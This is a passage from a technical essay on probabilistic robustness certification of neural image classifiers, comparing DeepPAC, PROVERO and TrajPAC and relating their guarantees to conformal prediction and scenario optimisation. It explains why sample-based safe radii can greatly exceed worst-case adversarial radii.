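In the 2021 experiments, the second batch had 8,000 samples at ε = 0.01, enough to refit 32 of the 785 coefficients. At ε = 0.001 it had 20,000 samples, enough to refit only two. Nearly the whole surrogate therefore comes from the first batch. Li and colleagues attribute DeepPAC's low sensitivity to ε and η to the precision of the first fit, which leaves the second fit little to correct.

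The margin from the first batch would not be useful as a guarantee. At ε = 0.01, that batch had 2,000 samples for 786 variables, so the average bound d/(K + 1) allows such a fit to exceed its own margin on up to 39% of the ball. The second batch gives a usable margin because it has only κ + 1 variables to fit.

Stepwise splitting extends the same idea to large photographs. DeepPAC divides a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels into a 32 × 32 grid of cells, each 7 × 7 pixels. All pixels in a cell share one coefficient for red, one for green and one for blue, so the first fit has 3,072 coefficients for the pixels instead of 150,528. DeepPAC then ranks the cells by the combined size of their coefficients. It keeps the coefficients of the lower three quarters, splits each cell in the top quarter into four, and fits the new cells on new samples. Li and colleagues repeat this for six rounds of 20,000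 samples each, then use linear programming for the remaining coefficients and the margin. On a photograph of a golf ball, the splitting concentrated on the edge of the ball and the logo.

### A fresh sample for the margin

After separate fitting, the tester has a surrogate for each label but no joint guarantee. DeepPAC restores the guarantee by drawing new images, computing the residual of every surrogate on each, and solving one last problem:

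minimise λ subject to |Δ̃_i(x) − Δ_i(x)| ≤ λ for every new image x and every wrong label i.

The coefficients are now constants and λ is the only variable. By the simple formula, 1,582 new images are enough for ε = 0.01 and η = 0.001, regardless of the number of pixels or labels. The solution for λ is the largest residual, so no solver is needed. *SAVER* (Sivaramakrishnan, Pilipovsky and colleagues, 2024) uses the same one-variable problem without a surrogate. It measures how far each sampled network output lies outside a safe set and takes the largest value as the distance by which the set must grow.

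The residual exceeds some threshold t on exactly a fraction ε of the ball. The largest of the K residuals is too small a margin only if all K fall below t. This happens with probability (1 − ε)^K, as in the zero-failure test, so 688 new images are enough.

The margin from the fresh sample is valid whether the surrogate came from least squares, from far too few samples or from a guess. A poor surrogate only makes the margin larger. The limit on κ in focused learning is therefore unnecessary for the final guarantee when a fresh sample follows. The guarantee does require that the new images play no part in the fitting, and that the tester doesn't keep drawing fresh samples until one gives a small margin.

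Statisticians call this procedure split conformal prediction. It fits a predictor on one part of the data, ranks its errors on a held-out part, and uses an error near the top of the ranking as the half-width of an interval around each future prediction. *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization* (2026) describes this step in control problems as choosing a safety margin from held-out errors. *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (2023) proves that split conformal prediction reduces to a scenario problem.

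A tester can use this connection to get a smaller margin from the same data. O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos (2025), in *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization*, treat the ranking of errors as a one-variable scenario problem in which the tester discards some of the constraints. Discarding the k largest residuals requires the same number of samples as allowing k failures in a binomial test. With the 1,582 images of the simple formula, a tester could decide in advance to ignore the four largest residuals and use the fifth largest as the margin, and still have ε = 0.01 and η = 0.001. If a few images have unusually large residuals, this could make the margin considerably smaller.

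DeepPAC also uses the same margin for every label, so one badly fitted surrogate makes all the others harder to certify. A tester could give each label its own margin instead. *Multi-Variable Conformal Prediction* (2026) uses scenario theory to calibrate several variables at once in this way. For nine labels, the simple formula would require 3,182 new images.

### The surrogate's maximum as a candidate attack

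Finding the maximum of an affine function over the ball takes only the signs of its coefficients. The maximising image for label i has pixels

x_j = x̂_j + r if c_i,j > 0, and x_j = x̂_j − r otherwise,

and the surrogate's value there is Δ̃_i(x̂) + r · (|c_i,1| + … + |c_i,m|). Every pixel moves by the full radius in the direction that favours the wrong label. The well-known fast gradient sign attack changes an image in the same way but uses the network's own gradient, which requires access to the weights. (On real images the result may fall below 0 or above 255, so the tester has to cut it off at those limits before using it as an image.)

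DeepPAC runs the network on the maximising image, which is a candidate adversarial input. If the network mislabels the image, the ball is not strictly robust. Otherwise, the candidate is spurious and DeepPAC can try another wrong label. A ball with neither a certificate nor a misclassified candidate remains undecided.

The 2021 version of the two-input example shows how the certificate and the candidate can disagree. Its fitted constant was −10.4051, exactly 12 higher, while the other coefficients and the margin were the same. The surrogate reaches 1.49 at (1, −1) before the margin is added, so there is no certificate, and the network misclassifies that corner. Li and colleagues also fitted the same network at ε = 0.4, with only 55 samples. The surrogate's maximum plus the margin was then −1.56, which is low enough for a certificate, but one extra run of the network on the corner still exposes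 the error.

A second network in the 2021 version shows the opposite problem. Its surrogate has coefficients −43.9568, 26.1851 and −4.7748 and a margin of 21.9271. The surrogate's maximum is again at (1, −1), where adding the margin gives about 8.9, so DeepPAC does not issue a certificate. The network labels (1, −1) correctly but misclassifies other points in the square. There is no other wrong label to try, because there are only two labels.

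The coefficients also show which pixels an attack does not need to change. For each of six networks, Li and colleagues looked for changes to an MNIST image of a five that would make the network prefer "three". Changing only the pixels with the largest effect on the surrogate was enough in every case. These pixels made up between 32% and 57% of the image, depending on the network. The resulting images lay almost exactly on the decision boundary, with "three" ahead by at most 0.02.

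The method also worked on a commercial system whose weights were unavailable, the image-recognition service of the Chinese company Baidu. Li and colleagues tested it on one of Baidu's own sample pictures, a dandelion against the sky, which the service scored at 0.758 for "dandelion" and 0.600 for "sky". With a radius of 5 out of 255, ε = 0.01 and η = 0.001, DeepPAC used 49,600 samples and found that the surrogate's maximum was above zero, so it could not certify the ball. When Li and colleagues submitted the maximising image to the service, "sky" scored 0.791 and "dandelion" 0.621.

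## Is the guarantee about the learned model logically stronger?

DeepPAC does more work than a pass-or-fail test before it certifies a ball. Li and colleagues describe the property it certifies, PAC-model robustness, as stronger than PAC robustness. One property is logically stronger than another if it implies the other but the other doesn't imply it. They prove that PAC-model robustness implies PAC robustness, but they do not consider the converse.

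### From the surrogate to the network

The proof, Proposition 3.3 in their paper, is a chain of three inequalities:

P( Δ_i(x) < 0 for every i )
≥ P( Δ_i(x) ≤ Δ̃_i(x) + λ for every i )
≥ P( |Δ̃_i(x) − Δ_i(x)| ≤ λ for every i )
≥ 1 − ε.

The first inequality holds because the surrogate plus the margin is negative on the whole ball, and the second because a residual within the margin keeps the score difference at or below that sum. The bottom line is the definition of a PAC model. Only the bottom line depends on the sample, so the confidence remains 1 − η throughout. (The printed proof has Δ ≤ 0 in the top line, which would count a tie as correct, but the same argument gives the strict inequality.)

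The proof about the surrogate covers every image in the ball, but the step from the surrogate to the network covers only a share 1 − ε of them. With ε = 0.01 and η = 0.001, a DeepPAC certificate and a run of 688 samples with no misclassifications therefore both support the conclusion, with 99.9% confidence, that the network misclassifies at most 1% of the ball.

The true failure rate may be much lower than the share of images with residuals beyond the margin. If the surrogate is −30 at some image and the margin is 10, a residual of 25 exceeds the margin but leaves the label correct. In the two-input example, the residual exceeded the margin on about 0.14% of the square, while the score difference reached zero only at one corner. But a tester can't claim the lower rate without measuring it, because the guarantee doesn't limit how large a residual can be once it exceeds the margin.

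### The converse

Now suppose that a network misclassifies at most a share ε of the ball. This property of the network does not depend on a tester's confidence in it, so the argument does not involve η. Is there always a surrogate that makes the network PAC-model robust? The answer is not in the DeepPAC paper, but it can be derived in a few lines.

If any function may serve as a surrogate, the answer is yes. Define

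Δ̃_i(x) = Δ_i(x) where Δ_i(x) < 0, and Δ̃_i(x) = −1 elsewhere,

and set the margin to zero. On every correctly classified image the surrogate equals the network's score difference, so the residuals are zero on at least a share 1 − ε of the ball. The surrogate is also negative everywhere. Both conditions for PAC-model robustness hold, and the two properties coincide.

Nobody could use this surrogate in practice, because writing it down requires knowing the network's output on every image, and it replaces exactly the errors that a tester is looking for. But it shows that any extra strength must come from restricting the surrogate. It also counts against a remark by Li and colleagues that, for fixed ε and η, a smaller margin indicates a property closer to strict robustness, because here the margin is zero and the network may still fail on a full share ε of the ball.

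DeepPAC restricts surrogates to affine functions, which cannot curve to fit individual errors. As the definition stands, even this restriction adds almost nothing, because the margin can be arbitrarily large. Suppose that every score difference lies between −24 and −2 on 99% of the ball. The constant −13 is then within 11 of all of them, and −13 + 11 = −2, which is negative. A constant is an affine function with all pixel coefficients zero, so this network is PAC-model robust at ε = 0.01.

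The same construction works for nearly every PAC-robust network. A network's scores are bounded on the ball, so every score difference is at least −M for some number M. If the network fails on less than a share ε, then for some δ > 0 every score difference is at most −δ on a share 1 − ε. The constant −(M + δ)/2 with margin (M − δ)/2 then satisfies both conditions, provided that DeepPAC's coefficient limits allow it. PAC robustness and PAC-model robustness with affine surrogates can differ only for a network that fails on exactly a share ε.

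### What the fit adds

The difference between the tools must therefore come from how DeepPAC chooses its surrogate. The definition is satisfied if any suitable surrogate exists, but DeepPAC fits one surrogate as closely as it can, keeping the margin small, and issues a certificate only if that surrogate passes.

This can make DeepPAC refuse a network that is strictly robust. Take a network with one input x between −1 and 1, one ReLU node and the score difference

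Δ(x) = −1 − 10 · max(0, −x).

The score difference is −1 for positive x and falls to −11 at x = −1, so the network is correct on the whole interval. The affine surrogate with the smallest possible margin is −3.5 + 5x, with a margin of 2.5. At x = 1 this surrogate is 1.5, and adding the margin gives 4, so there is no certificate. The constant surrogate −6 has a margin of 5, twice as large, but adding it gives −1, so the certificate would hold.

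A network may therefore have PAC-model robustness even if DeepPAC fails to verify it. Li and colleagues describe their tool as a sound way to verify the property, but don't claim that it is complete.

They also nearly make the argument about constants. In their framework, a tool like PROVERO simplifies the network to a function that is 0 for a correct label and 1 for a wrong one, and uses the constant 0 as its surrogate. They mention another method that uses a constant score difference. They think such surrogates are too weak to describe a network's behaviour well, and that a better one will give more accurate results. Experiments can test this prediction, but greater accuracy wouldn't make one property imply more about the network than the other.

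### A statement about residuals and a proof about the surrogate

A model-level guarantee consists of two separate claims:

- **Residual claim:** with confidence 1 − η, every residual is at most λ on at least a share 1 − ε of the test distribution.
- **Surrogate claim:** the surrogate plus λ is negative on the whole ball.

The residual claim is a sample-level guarantee of the same form as one from a pass-or-fail test, with "the residuals are at most λ" in place of "the label is correct". The surrogate claim involves neither probability nor the network. So it is misleading to describe the guarantee as one on the model level "instead of" the sample distribution. If the images came from some other distribution, the surrogate claim would remain true, but the tester would no longer know how often the surrogate resembles the network.

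*Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (2026) fits a linear surrogate to the motion of a controlled system, then measures its prediction errors on separate trajectories and uses those errors to widen the predicted sets of states. With confidence 1 − δ, a new trajectory stays inside the sets at every time step with probability at least 1 − α. The paper states that this guarantee refers to the data distribution, which depends on the starting states and on the policy that controlled the system during data collection. A different policy could produce trajectories that the guarantee doesn't cover.

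The two kinds of test also need the same number of fresh samples, 688 for ε = 0.01 and η = 0.001, if the tester uses the largest residual as the margin. O'Sullivan and colleagues prove that, when no two residuals tie, the confidence with n samples is exactly 1 − (1 − ε)^n, so 688 is the minimum for this margin. The share of the ball beyond the margin is then 1/689 on average, or about 0.15%. DeepPAC also needs earlier samples to fit the surrogate.

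In a pass-or-fail test, the criterion is fixed and the sample may fail it. A sample of residuals always yields some margin, and the certificate depends on whether that margin is small enough. This can also be turned into a pass-or-fail test, because the surrogate is known before the tester draws the fresh images, so the tester can compute its highest value in the ball. If that value is −5, DeepPAC issues the certificate exactly when every residual in the fresh sample is below 5.

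Any image that meets this criterion has the correct label, but some correctly labelled images don't meet it. Suppose the surrogate is −20 at an image and the network's score difference is −14. The label is correct by a wide margin, but the image fails the criterion because the residual is 6. It would also fail with a score difference of −26, although the network would then be even further from an error.

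DeepPAC's procedure is stronger in that, on the same fresh images, it never certifies a ball if any image failed, and it refuses some balls in which every image passed. But once both tests have passed, they put the same limit on the share of the ball that the network misclassifies. Part of the extra strictness is also unrelated to robustness. Proposition 3.3 uses only the upper side of the margin, so a tester could ignore residuals where the network's score difference lies below the surrogate, and the image at −26 would then no longer count against the network.

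### Scenario optimisation, conformal prediction and holdout tests

A tester can establish the residual claim in several ways, and it would matter if one of them gave a stronger guarantee from the same data. Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026), in *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*, compare three methods for estimating the set of states that a moving system can reach. All three have counterparts in the testing of networks:

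- Scenario optimisation chooses the set by solving an optimisation problem on the samples, as DeepPAC's full linear programme does for the surrogate and the margin.
- Split conformal prediction starts from an existing set and adjusts its boundary using ranked errors on fresh samples, as a tester does when choosing a margin from ranked residuals.
- The holdout method leaves the set as it is and counts how many fresh samples fall outside, as in a pass-or-fail test.

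Of the three, only scenario optimisation can learn the set and guarantee it from the same data. All three need independent samples in this comparison.

If k of K fresh samples fall outside the set, the holdout method applies the binomial bound to k. Conformal prediction requires the tester to fix the permitted error rate before seeing the data. To use the observed count, Dietrich and colleagues make the conformal guarantee hold for all K + 1 possible counts at once, allowing each a failure probability of η/(K + 1). They prove that the resulting bound is always looser than the holdout bound.

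They measured the difference on a Duffing oscillator, a standard example of a chaotic system, with η = 10⁻⁹ and 50 trials for each sample size. With 1,500 test samples, the average bound on the error rate was 2.26% for the holdout method and 2.80% for conformal prediction. With 15,000 samples, the average bounds were 0.73% and 0.84%.

The penalty can be larger at ordinary settings. For 688 samples without a violation and η = 0.001, the conformal bound would be 1.93% instead of 1%. But the theorem's penalty comes from dividing η among the possible counts, which is only necessary if the tester chooses the count based on the data. A tester who decides in advance to use the largest residual avoids the penalty and gets 1% again.

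Dietrich and colleagues also prove that conformal prediction and scenario optimisation with discarded samples can produce identical sets. The shape of the set must already be fixed, so that the scenario problem has only one variable, the threshold at the boundary. The number of samples, S, and the error rate, ε, must also satisfy two equations at once. They did not solve these equations, which they describe as numerically unstable.

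The matched case seems to be empty in practice. One of the equations gives ε ≈ 1/(2S · ln(1/η)), so at η = 10⁻⁹, εS is about 0.024. Conformal prediction gives a finite threshold only if (S + 1)ε is at least 1, and here it is well below 1. O'Sullivan and colleagues' result provides a firmer link, because it holds whenever the tester decides beforehand how many of the largest errors to ignore.

In their experiment, Dietrich and colleagues instead gave both methods the same number of samples, with an error rate of 5% and η = 10⁻⁹. With 72,347 samples, the scenario method discarded 3,231, and the two methods produced almost identical sets. Both reduced the volume of the original set by 2.6. With 1,047 samples, the scenario method discarded six and reduced the volume by 0.2, while conformal prediction reduced it by 3.2.

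The smaller conformal set has a weaker guarantee. Its 5% error rate is an average over many possible calibration samples, and the standard formula sets its threshold so that 51 of the 1,047 samples fall outside. The experiment used a sample just large enough to keep the true coverage within five percentage points of the target, so at the stated confidence the error rate could be as high as 10%. The scenario set's error rate is at most 5% at the same confidence. For guarantees of this kind, Dietrich and colleagues recommend the holdout method or scenario optimisation. The 2026 paper *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization* extends the correspondence to more general ways of discarding samples, and describes the extension as "primarily interpretive" in value rather than mathematically stronger than classical scenario theory.

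Coppola and Mazo (2025) raise a more basic objection in *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals*. They argue that training-conditional conformal prediction, the variant with a separate confidence level that Dietrich and colleagues use, cannot certify a failure rate, though they leave open whether another formulation could. In their example, a tester samples two states of a system, each either safe or unsafe. With their settings, the conformal prediction is "safe or unsafe" if both states are unsafe, and "safe" otherwise. If the true unsafe rate, b, is above the permitted rate, E, the prediction "safe" is wrong too often, and the conformal guarantee holds only because the method gives the uninformative prediction "safe or unsafe" with probability b². Coppola and Mazo conclude that the guarantee provides no confidence interval for b.

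A tester cannot attach the stated confidence to "b is at most E" regardless of which prediction comes out, but can report "at most E" after the prediction "safe" and "inconclusive" after the other. When b is above E, the probability of reporting "at most E" is 1 − b², which is less than 1 − E². For E = 0.9 this limit is 19%, the same as for a binomial test that allows one failure in two samples. DeepPAC's certificates also work this way, since a margin that is too wide leads to no certificate rather than a false one.

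Coppola and Mazo also warn against choosing the conformal error rate after looking at the calibration data, a mistake they find in the earlier paper on neural reachable tubes. Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak make the same criticism. A tester who wants to use the observed number of violations can apply the binomial bound directly.

Relabelling the guarantee does not remove the error rate from any of these methods. Dietrich, Devonport and colleagues (2025) argue in *Data-Driven Reachability with Scenario Optimization and the Holdout Method* that a deterministic guarantee from samples needs extra assumptions about the system and a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of state variables. The ball around an MNIST digit poses a similar problem. It has 2^784 (about 10^236) corners, and testing all of them would still leave the interior unchecked.

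### TrajPAC and the "far stronger" property

*TrajPAC* makes a bolder claim for the model-level property than Li and colleagues do. It tests networks that take 3.2 seconds of a pedestrian's path as input and predict the next 4.8 seconds. The tester may shift every observed position, including those of neighbouring pedestrians, by up to 3 centimetres in each coordinate. Because the task has no class labels, the surrogate approximates a distance instead of a score difference. For label robustness, this is the average distance between the predicted path and the path the pedestrian actually took, with a limit of 1 metre. For pure robustness, it is the distance from the network's original predictions, with a limit of half a metre. The networks' predictions are random, so the guarantee covers that randomness as well as the random shifts, with ε = η = 0.01.

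The tool returns one of three verdicts:

- **YES** if the surrogate's maximum plus the margin is below the limit.
- **NO** if that sum is above the limit and the tool has found a real counterexample, either among the samples or by running the network at the surrogate's maximum.
- **UNKNOWN** if the sum is above the limit but the tool has found no counterexample.

Requiring a surrogate as a witness adds almost no logical strength to PAC robustness, because a constant surrogate qualifies and nearly every PAC-robust network has one. *TrajPAC* instead describes the property established by a YES as "far stronger" than PAC robustness, especially PAC robustness obtained by hypothesis testing or confidence intervals, because a surrogate witnesses it. A fitted surrogate is more useful than a constant one because it can be used to see which positions matter and to choose an input to try.

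After a YES, TrajPAC does not run the network on the surrogate's worst-case input. The paper explains that a real counterexample wouldn't violate PAC-model robustness, which permits failures with probability up to ε. This is correct, but if PAC-model robustness were much closer to strict robustness than PAC robustness is, one would expect a known counterexample to count against it. With one more run of the network, the user could at least learn whether the surrogate's worst case is a real failure.

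The paper's measurements show that a YES is harder to obtain than a sample with no failures. For label robustness, the surrogate's upper bound exceeded the largest distance in the sample by an average of 0.20 to 0.38 metres, depending on the network. For pure robustness, the average gap was 0.06 to 0.16 metres. If the largest sampled distance were 0.9 metres and the limit were 1 metre, a pass-or-fail test would find no failure, but an average label robustness gap would push the upper bound over the limit and prevent a YES.

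*TrajPAC* presents these gaps as evidence that its bounds are tight, and calls the tool "empirically sound" because PGD attacks found no counterexample in any YES case. The attacks covered two of the four networks, Trajectron++ and AgentFormer, and also found no counterexamples in the UNKNOWN cases. For AgentFormer, TrajPAC found label-robustness counterexamples on most of the paths, but PGD succeeded on only a minority of these. Because PGD missed counterexamples known to exist, its failure to find any in the YES cases is only weak evidence that there are none.

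## Why do the two methods report such different safe radii?

On MNIST digits, PROVERO usually reports a safe radius above 100 grey levels out of 255, while DeepPAC reports a far smaller one for the same image and network. Li and colleagues ran both tools with ε = 0.01 and η = 0.001, so the permitted error rate can't explain the gap. The gap can appear even when both tools work correctly. An invented network, taken from neither paper and simple enough to solve by hand, produces a gap of about twenty to one.

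### A network that averages its pixels

Suppose that an image has 784 pixels, that there is only one wrong label, and that the score difference is

Δ(x) = −b + (u_1 + … + u_784)/784,

where u_j is the change to pixel j and b is a positive number. The network fails once the average change reaches b. If every pixel may change by at most r, the worst case is to raise all of them by r, which makes the average change r. The strict safe radius is therefore b.

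A tester who samples the ball draws each u_j uniformly between −r and r. Some pixels go up and others go down, so most of the changes cancel. A single change has a standard deviation of r/√3, and the average of 784 independent changes has one of r/(28√3), or about r/48.5. By the normal approximation, the average exceeds z · r/48.5 with probability ε, where z is the normal quantile for ε, the number of standard deviations that a normal variable exceeds with that probability. For ε = 0.01, z is 2.326. The network fails on exactly a share ε of the ball when

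z · r/48.5 = b, which means r = 48.5 · b/z.

At ε = 0.01 this radius is 20.8b. If b is 5 grey levels, an attacker succeeds at radius 5, but fewer than 1% of random samples fail at radii up to 104.

A stricter error rate helps surprisingly little:

| Error rate ε | Clean samples needed at 99.9% confidence | Largest radius with at most a share ε of failures | Radius from an affine surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
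| 0.1 | 66 | 37.8b | b |
| 0.01 | 688 | 20.8b | b |
| 0.001 | 6,905 | 15.7b | b |
| One in a million | 6.9 million | 10.2b | b |
| One in a billion | 6.9 billion | 8.1b | b |

A test with finitely many samples will usually stop a little below the radius in the third column, because it needs more than the minimum evidence. The tester would need an error rate below 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to bring the sample-level radius down to 2b.

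DeepPAC reports b at every error rate. The score difference is an affine function of the pixels, so 2,000 samples are enough to determine its 785 coefficients exactly. The residuals and the margin are then zero. The surrogate's largest value on the ball is −b + r, which is negative exactly when r is below b.

DeepPAC gets this answer from the same kind of random images as PROVERO, and none of them is close to the worst case. In 10,000 samples, the largest average change would be about 0.08r, while the worst image, at a corner of the ball, has an average change of r. The surrogate extends the fitted slope about twelve times further than any sampled image. This is correct here because the score difference is linear, but the statistical guarantee doesn't depend on linearity and would still hold if the network behaved very differently in that corner.

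### The ratio for other weights

Other linear score differences give some pixels more weight than others. Let

Δ(x) = −s + w_1·u_1 + … + w_m·u_m,

where s is the correct label's lead on the original image. Two measures of the weights matter. The L1 norm, ‖w‖₁, is the sum of their absolute values, and the L2 norm, ‖w‖₂, is the square root of the sum of their squares.

In the worst case, every pixel moves by r in the direction of its weight's sign. This raises the score difference by r‖w‖₁, so the strict safe radius is s/‖w‖₁. Random changes give the score difference a standard deviation of r‖w‖₂/√3, so the sample-level radius is √3 · s/(z‖w‖₂) if no few pixels dominate. The sample-level radius divided by the strict one is

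√3 · ‖w‖₁ / (z · ‖w‖₂).

The lead s cancels out of the ratio between the two radii. An image that the network classifies more confidently has a larger radius under both methods, but the ratio stays the same.

Geometrically, the ball is a cube and the network's decision boundary is a flat plane. As r grows, the cube first touches the plane at one corner. With 784 equal weights, that corner is at a Euclidean distance of 28r from the centre. Random images in the cube have a standard deviation of only 0.58r in that direction. The plane therefore has to cut the cube 1.34r from the centre before 1% of the volume lies beyond it, even though the corner is 28r away.

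The ratio of the two norms lies between 1 and √m. It reaches √m when all the weights have the same size, as in the example above. If only one pixel has any weight, nothing cancels and the normal approximation doesn't apply, but a direct calculation for ε = 0.01 gives a sample-level radius 1.02 times the strict one. For weights drawn at random from a normal distribution, the sample-level radius is about 17 times the strict one for an MNIST digit and about 230 times for a colour photograph with 150,528 pixel values.

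Cancellation also requires that pixels can change in both directions. Most of an MNIST image is black, and a black pixel cannot get darker. In the averaging example, suppose every pixel starts at 0 and the tester draws only valid images. The changes then lie between 0 and r, their average is close to r/2, and the sample-level radius at ε = 0.01 is only 1.9b. With weights of both signs, the upward changes would again partly cancel.

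### Does the ratio hold for trained networks?

The effect was known before either tool existed. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proved that linear classifiers tolerate about √m times as much random noise as adversarial change, measured in the L2 norm. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, extended this result to other norms. For the cube-shaped ball, they proved that this ratio is of the order ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂, up to constants that depend on ε.

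They also proved a version for networks whose decision boundary is nearly flat close to the image. In this version, the gradient at the nearest point of the boundary replaces w. But the boundary must stay nearly flat out to the random-noise radius, which can be many times the distance at which an attack succeeds.

Franceschi and colleagues checked the theory on a linear classifier that separates the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. For 1,000 test images, they searched for the smallest ball in which 1.5% of random samples failed. They fitted one constant to these results and reused it for VGG-19, a large photograph classifier, on 200 images. The predictions were close in both cases. For the cube-shaped ball, their formula puts the random-noise radius at about 11 times the worst-case radius for an MNIST digit and about 158 times for a 224 × 224-pixel colour photograph. They had to estimate the worst-case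 radius for VGG-19 with an attack, so the true ratio could be higher. Most photographs kept their label even when their pixel values were stored with only 3 bits, which changes nearly every pixel.

We should therefore expect an ordinary classifier with many inputs to have a very large sample-level radius. The exact factor varies with the network and the image, so it will not always be 21, as it was in the averaging example.

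### The DeepPAC experiments on small images

Li and colleagues compared the tools on twelve MNIST networks with about 45,000 to 1.65 million parameters. Six were fully connected networks that they had trained themselves. The other six were convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, and four of these had been trained with methods designed to make them resist attacks. For each of 25 images, they used binary search to find the largest radius that each tool reported as safe. DeepPAC used 2,000 samples for the first fit and 8,000 for the second.

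They also bounded the strict radius from below with ERAN, a sound verifier that computes ranges of possible values through the network, and from above with a 40-step PGD attack. PROVERO's radius was far larger than those of the other tools in every case. In most cases it was above 100 and exceeded the radius at which the attack succeeded. DeepPAC's radius mostly fell between ERAN's and the attack's.

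DeepPAC's radii also differed between networks in a plausible way. For 24 of the 25 images, the radius was larger on the first convolutional network than on the first fully connected one. For 21 images, it was larger still on a convolutional network trained with a defence.

On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, Li and colleagues fixed the radius at 2, 4, 6 or 8 out of 255 and measured each tool's robustness rate, the share of 100 images it accepted. For three convolutional networks, PROVERO's rate was higher than the upper limit set by the attack, and it hardly changed as the radius grew. ERAN could rarely verify a radius of 4 or more. DeepPAC's rates again fell between ERAN's rates and the attack's upper limit.

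The same geometry explains why the PROVERO rates are flat. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so equal weights would give a ratio of about 41 at ε = 0.01. Random noise of radius 8 would therefore cause at least 1% failures only on images with a strict radius below about 0.2 grey levels. Tests at radii 2 to 8 are too easy for the pass-or-fail method to distinguish one radius from another.

A further experiment covered five CIFAR-10 images and three large residual networks with 11 to 58 million parameters. DeepPAC's radii ranged from 1 to 17 grey levels. Raising the error rate or the significance level by a factor of ten or more changed them by at most one grey level, and reducing the first sample from 20,000 to 5,000 images lowered them by up to three. The permitted error rate has little effect on DeepPAC's radius because the radius depends mostly on the slope of the surrogate. In the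 averaging example, by contrast, raising ε from 0.01 to 0.1 nearly doubles the sample-level radius.

### Faithful to which property?

An evaluation is faithful to the extent that its verdict tracks the property the claim is about, so the same verdict can be faithful to one property but not another. If the claim is that no image in the ball fails, PROVERO's radii in these experiments are much too large, because an attack had found failures well inside them.

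But PROVERO only certifies that the share of failures is small. In the averaging example, less than 1% of images fail at a radius of 20b, so by that standard PROVERO is nearly exact and DeepPAC's radius of b is about twenty times too small. At 10b, fewer than one image in a million fails, yet DeepPAC would still not certify that radius, even though the certificate's error rate permits one failure in a hundred.

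Li and colleagues therefore mix two standards when they call existing estimates of PAC robustness "unnecessarily large" and say that their method improves the bound without worsening the confidence or error rate. A smaller radius may be closer to the strict radius, but that does not make it a better estimate of the radius at which 1% of the ball fails. One could compare the tools on this second standard by drawing a few million fresh images at each reported radius and counting the failures. Neither paper reports doing this.

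Their benchmark gives evidence about strict robustness, because the strict radius must lie between the radius ERAN certifies and the radius at which the attack succeeds. Most of DeepPAC's radii passed a check that most of PROVERO's failed. This is weaker evidence of DeepPAC's precision when the interval is wide. If ERAN certifies 2 and the attack succeeds at 30, a reported radius of 25 passes the check even if the strict radius is 4.

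The check also doesn't show whether the surrogate was necessary. Dividing every PROVERO radius by 20 would probably also place many of them between the verifier's radius and the attack's, although the division adds no information about any image. The surrogate improves on this only if it captures how the ratio differs between images, for example between one whose score depends on a few pixels and one whose score depends on hundreds. The formula suggests that it can, because the fitted coefficients provide an estimate of ‖w‖₁. A direct test would compare DeepPAC's radii and the rescaled PROVERO radii with the attack's, image by image.

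As further evidence for DeepPAC, Li and colleagues correlate each tool's safe radii with DeepGini, an index used to select test images on which a network is unsure of its label. Such images should have smaller safe radii, and the correlation was negative for every tool on all twelve MNIST networks. On the four networks trained with a defence, DeepPAC's correlations ranged from −0.65 to −0.74 and PROVERO's from −0.39 to −0.52. But PROVERO's correlation was stronger on six of the other eight networks. With 25 images per network, some of these differences could be chance. The index is also a poor test of faithfulness because it depends only on the scores for the original image. Both radii in the linear formula grow with the correct label's lead, so both should correlate with the index.

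### PROVERO's radius as a proxy for attack results

A user who cares about attacks might still want PROVERO's radius if it at least ranks images correctly. Baluta and colleagues use the term "adversarial hardness" for the largest radius that PROVERO accepts. They caution that it is "technically different" from the distance to the nearest misclassified image, but recommend it as a measure of robustness that doesn't depend on any particular attack.

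They computed it for 25 images on each of 38 networks, with a threshold of 0.001, a tolerance of 0.001 and 99% confidence. They then compared it with the smallest change at which each of two attacks, PGD and Carlini–Wagner, succeeded. PGD uses the same cube-shaped ball as the MNIST benchmark, while Carlini–Wagner measures change by the L2 norm. The average Pearson correlation, which is 1 for a perfect straight-line relationship, was 0.858 for PGD and 0.844 for Carlini–Wagner.

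The correlations vary widely around these averages. For PGD, they ranged from 0.58 to 0.98 across individual networks, and the five large photograph classifiers were all at 0.81 or below. For Carlini–Wagner, they ranged from 0.39 to 0.99. Baluta and colleagues report a significance level below 0.01 for every network, but a correlation of 0.39 from 25 images isn't significant at that level. Still, most of the correlations are high, and the relationship is much too strong to be an accident.

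Safe radii can be twenty times too large even when the correlation is high. In the averaging example, the sample-level radius is 20.8 times the strict one for every image, so the correlation is exactly 1. PROVERO would rank the images perfectly, but anyone who took its radii as protection against an attacker would overestimate the safe radius of every image. To recover the strict radii, the user would also need the ratio, which PROVERO doesn't estimate.

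Comparisons between networks are riskier, because the ratio can differ between them. Suppose one network gives all 784 pixels equal weight and has a strict radius of 4, while another relies on a single pixel and has a strict radius of 8. At ε = 0.01, their sample-level radii are about 83 and 8.2. PROVERO would rank the first network far ahead, although an attacker needs only half as large a change to fool it. Baluta and colleagues recommend adversarial hardness for comparing networks, but the correlations they report are between images on the same network. Real networks will rarely differ this much, but training against attacks could change how a network spreads its weight over the pixels, so the ratio might well differ between a defended network and an undefended one.

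Baluta and colleagues also found this gap without using a surrogate. PixelDP is a defence that adds random noise inside the network and computes a radius within which it guarantees that the predicted label won't change. For a PixelDP network trained on CIFAR-10, PROVERO accepted a radius five times as large, with a threshold and a tolerance of 1% each. Baluta and colleagues describe this as complementary information about robustness and don't claim that PixelDP's radius was too cautious for its own purpose.

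### Photographs without a certificate

DeepPAC's results on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, are harder to interpret. Li and colleagues tested two ResNet50 networks, each with about 25.6 million parameters. The first had been through training against attacks of up to 4/255 and the second against attacks of up to 8/255. They asked for a certificate at radius 4/255 on 50 photographs from ten classes, then on 50 from the full set of 1,000 classes:

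| Test | Trained against | Certified | Average time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 classes | 4/255 | 30 of 50 | 1,752 seconds |
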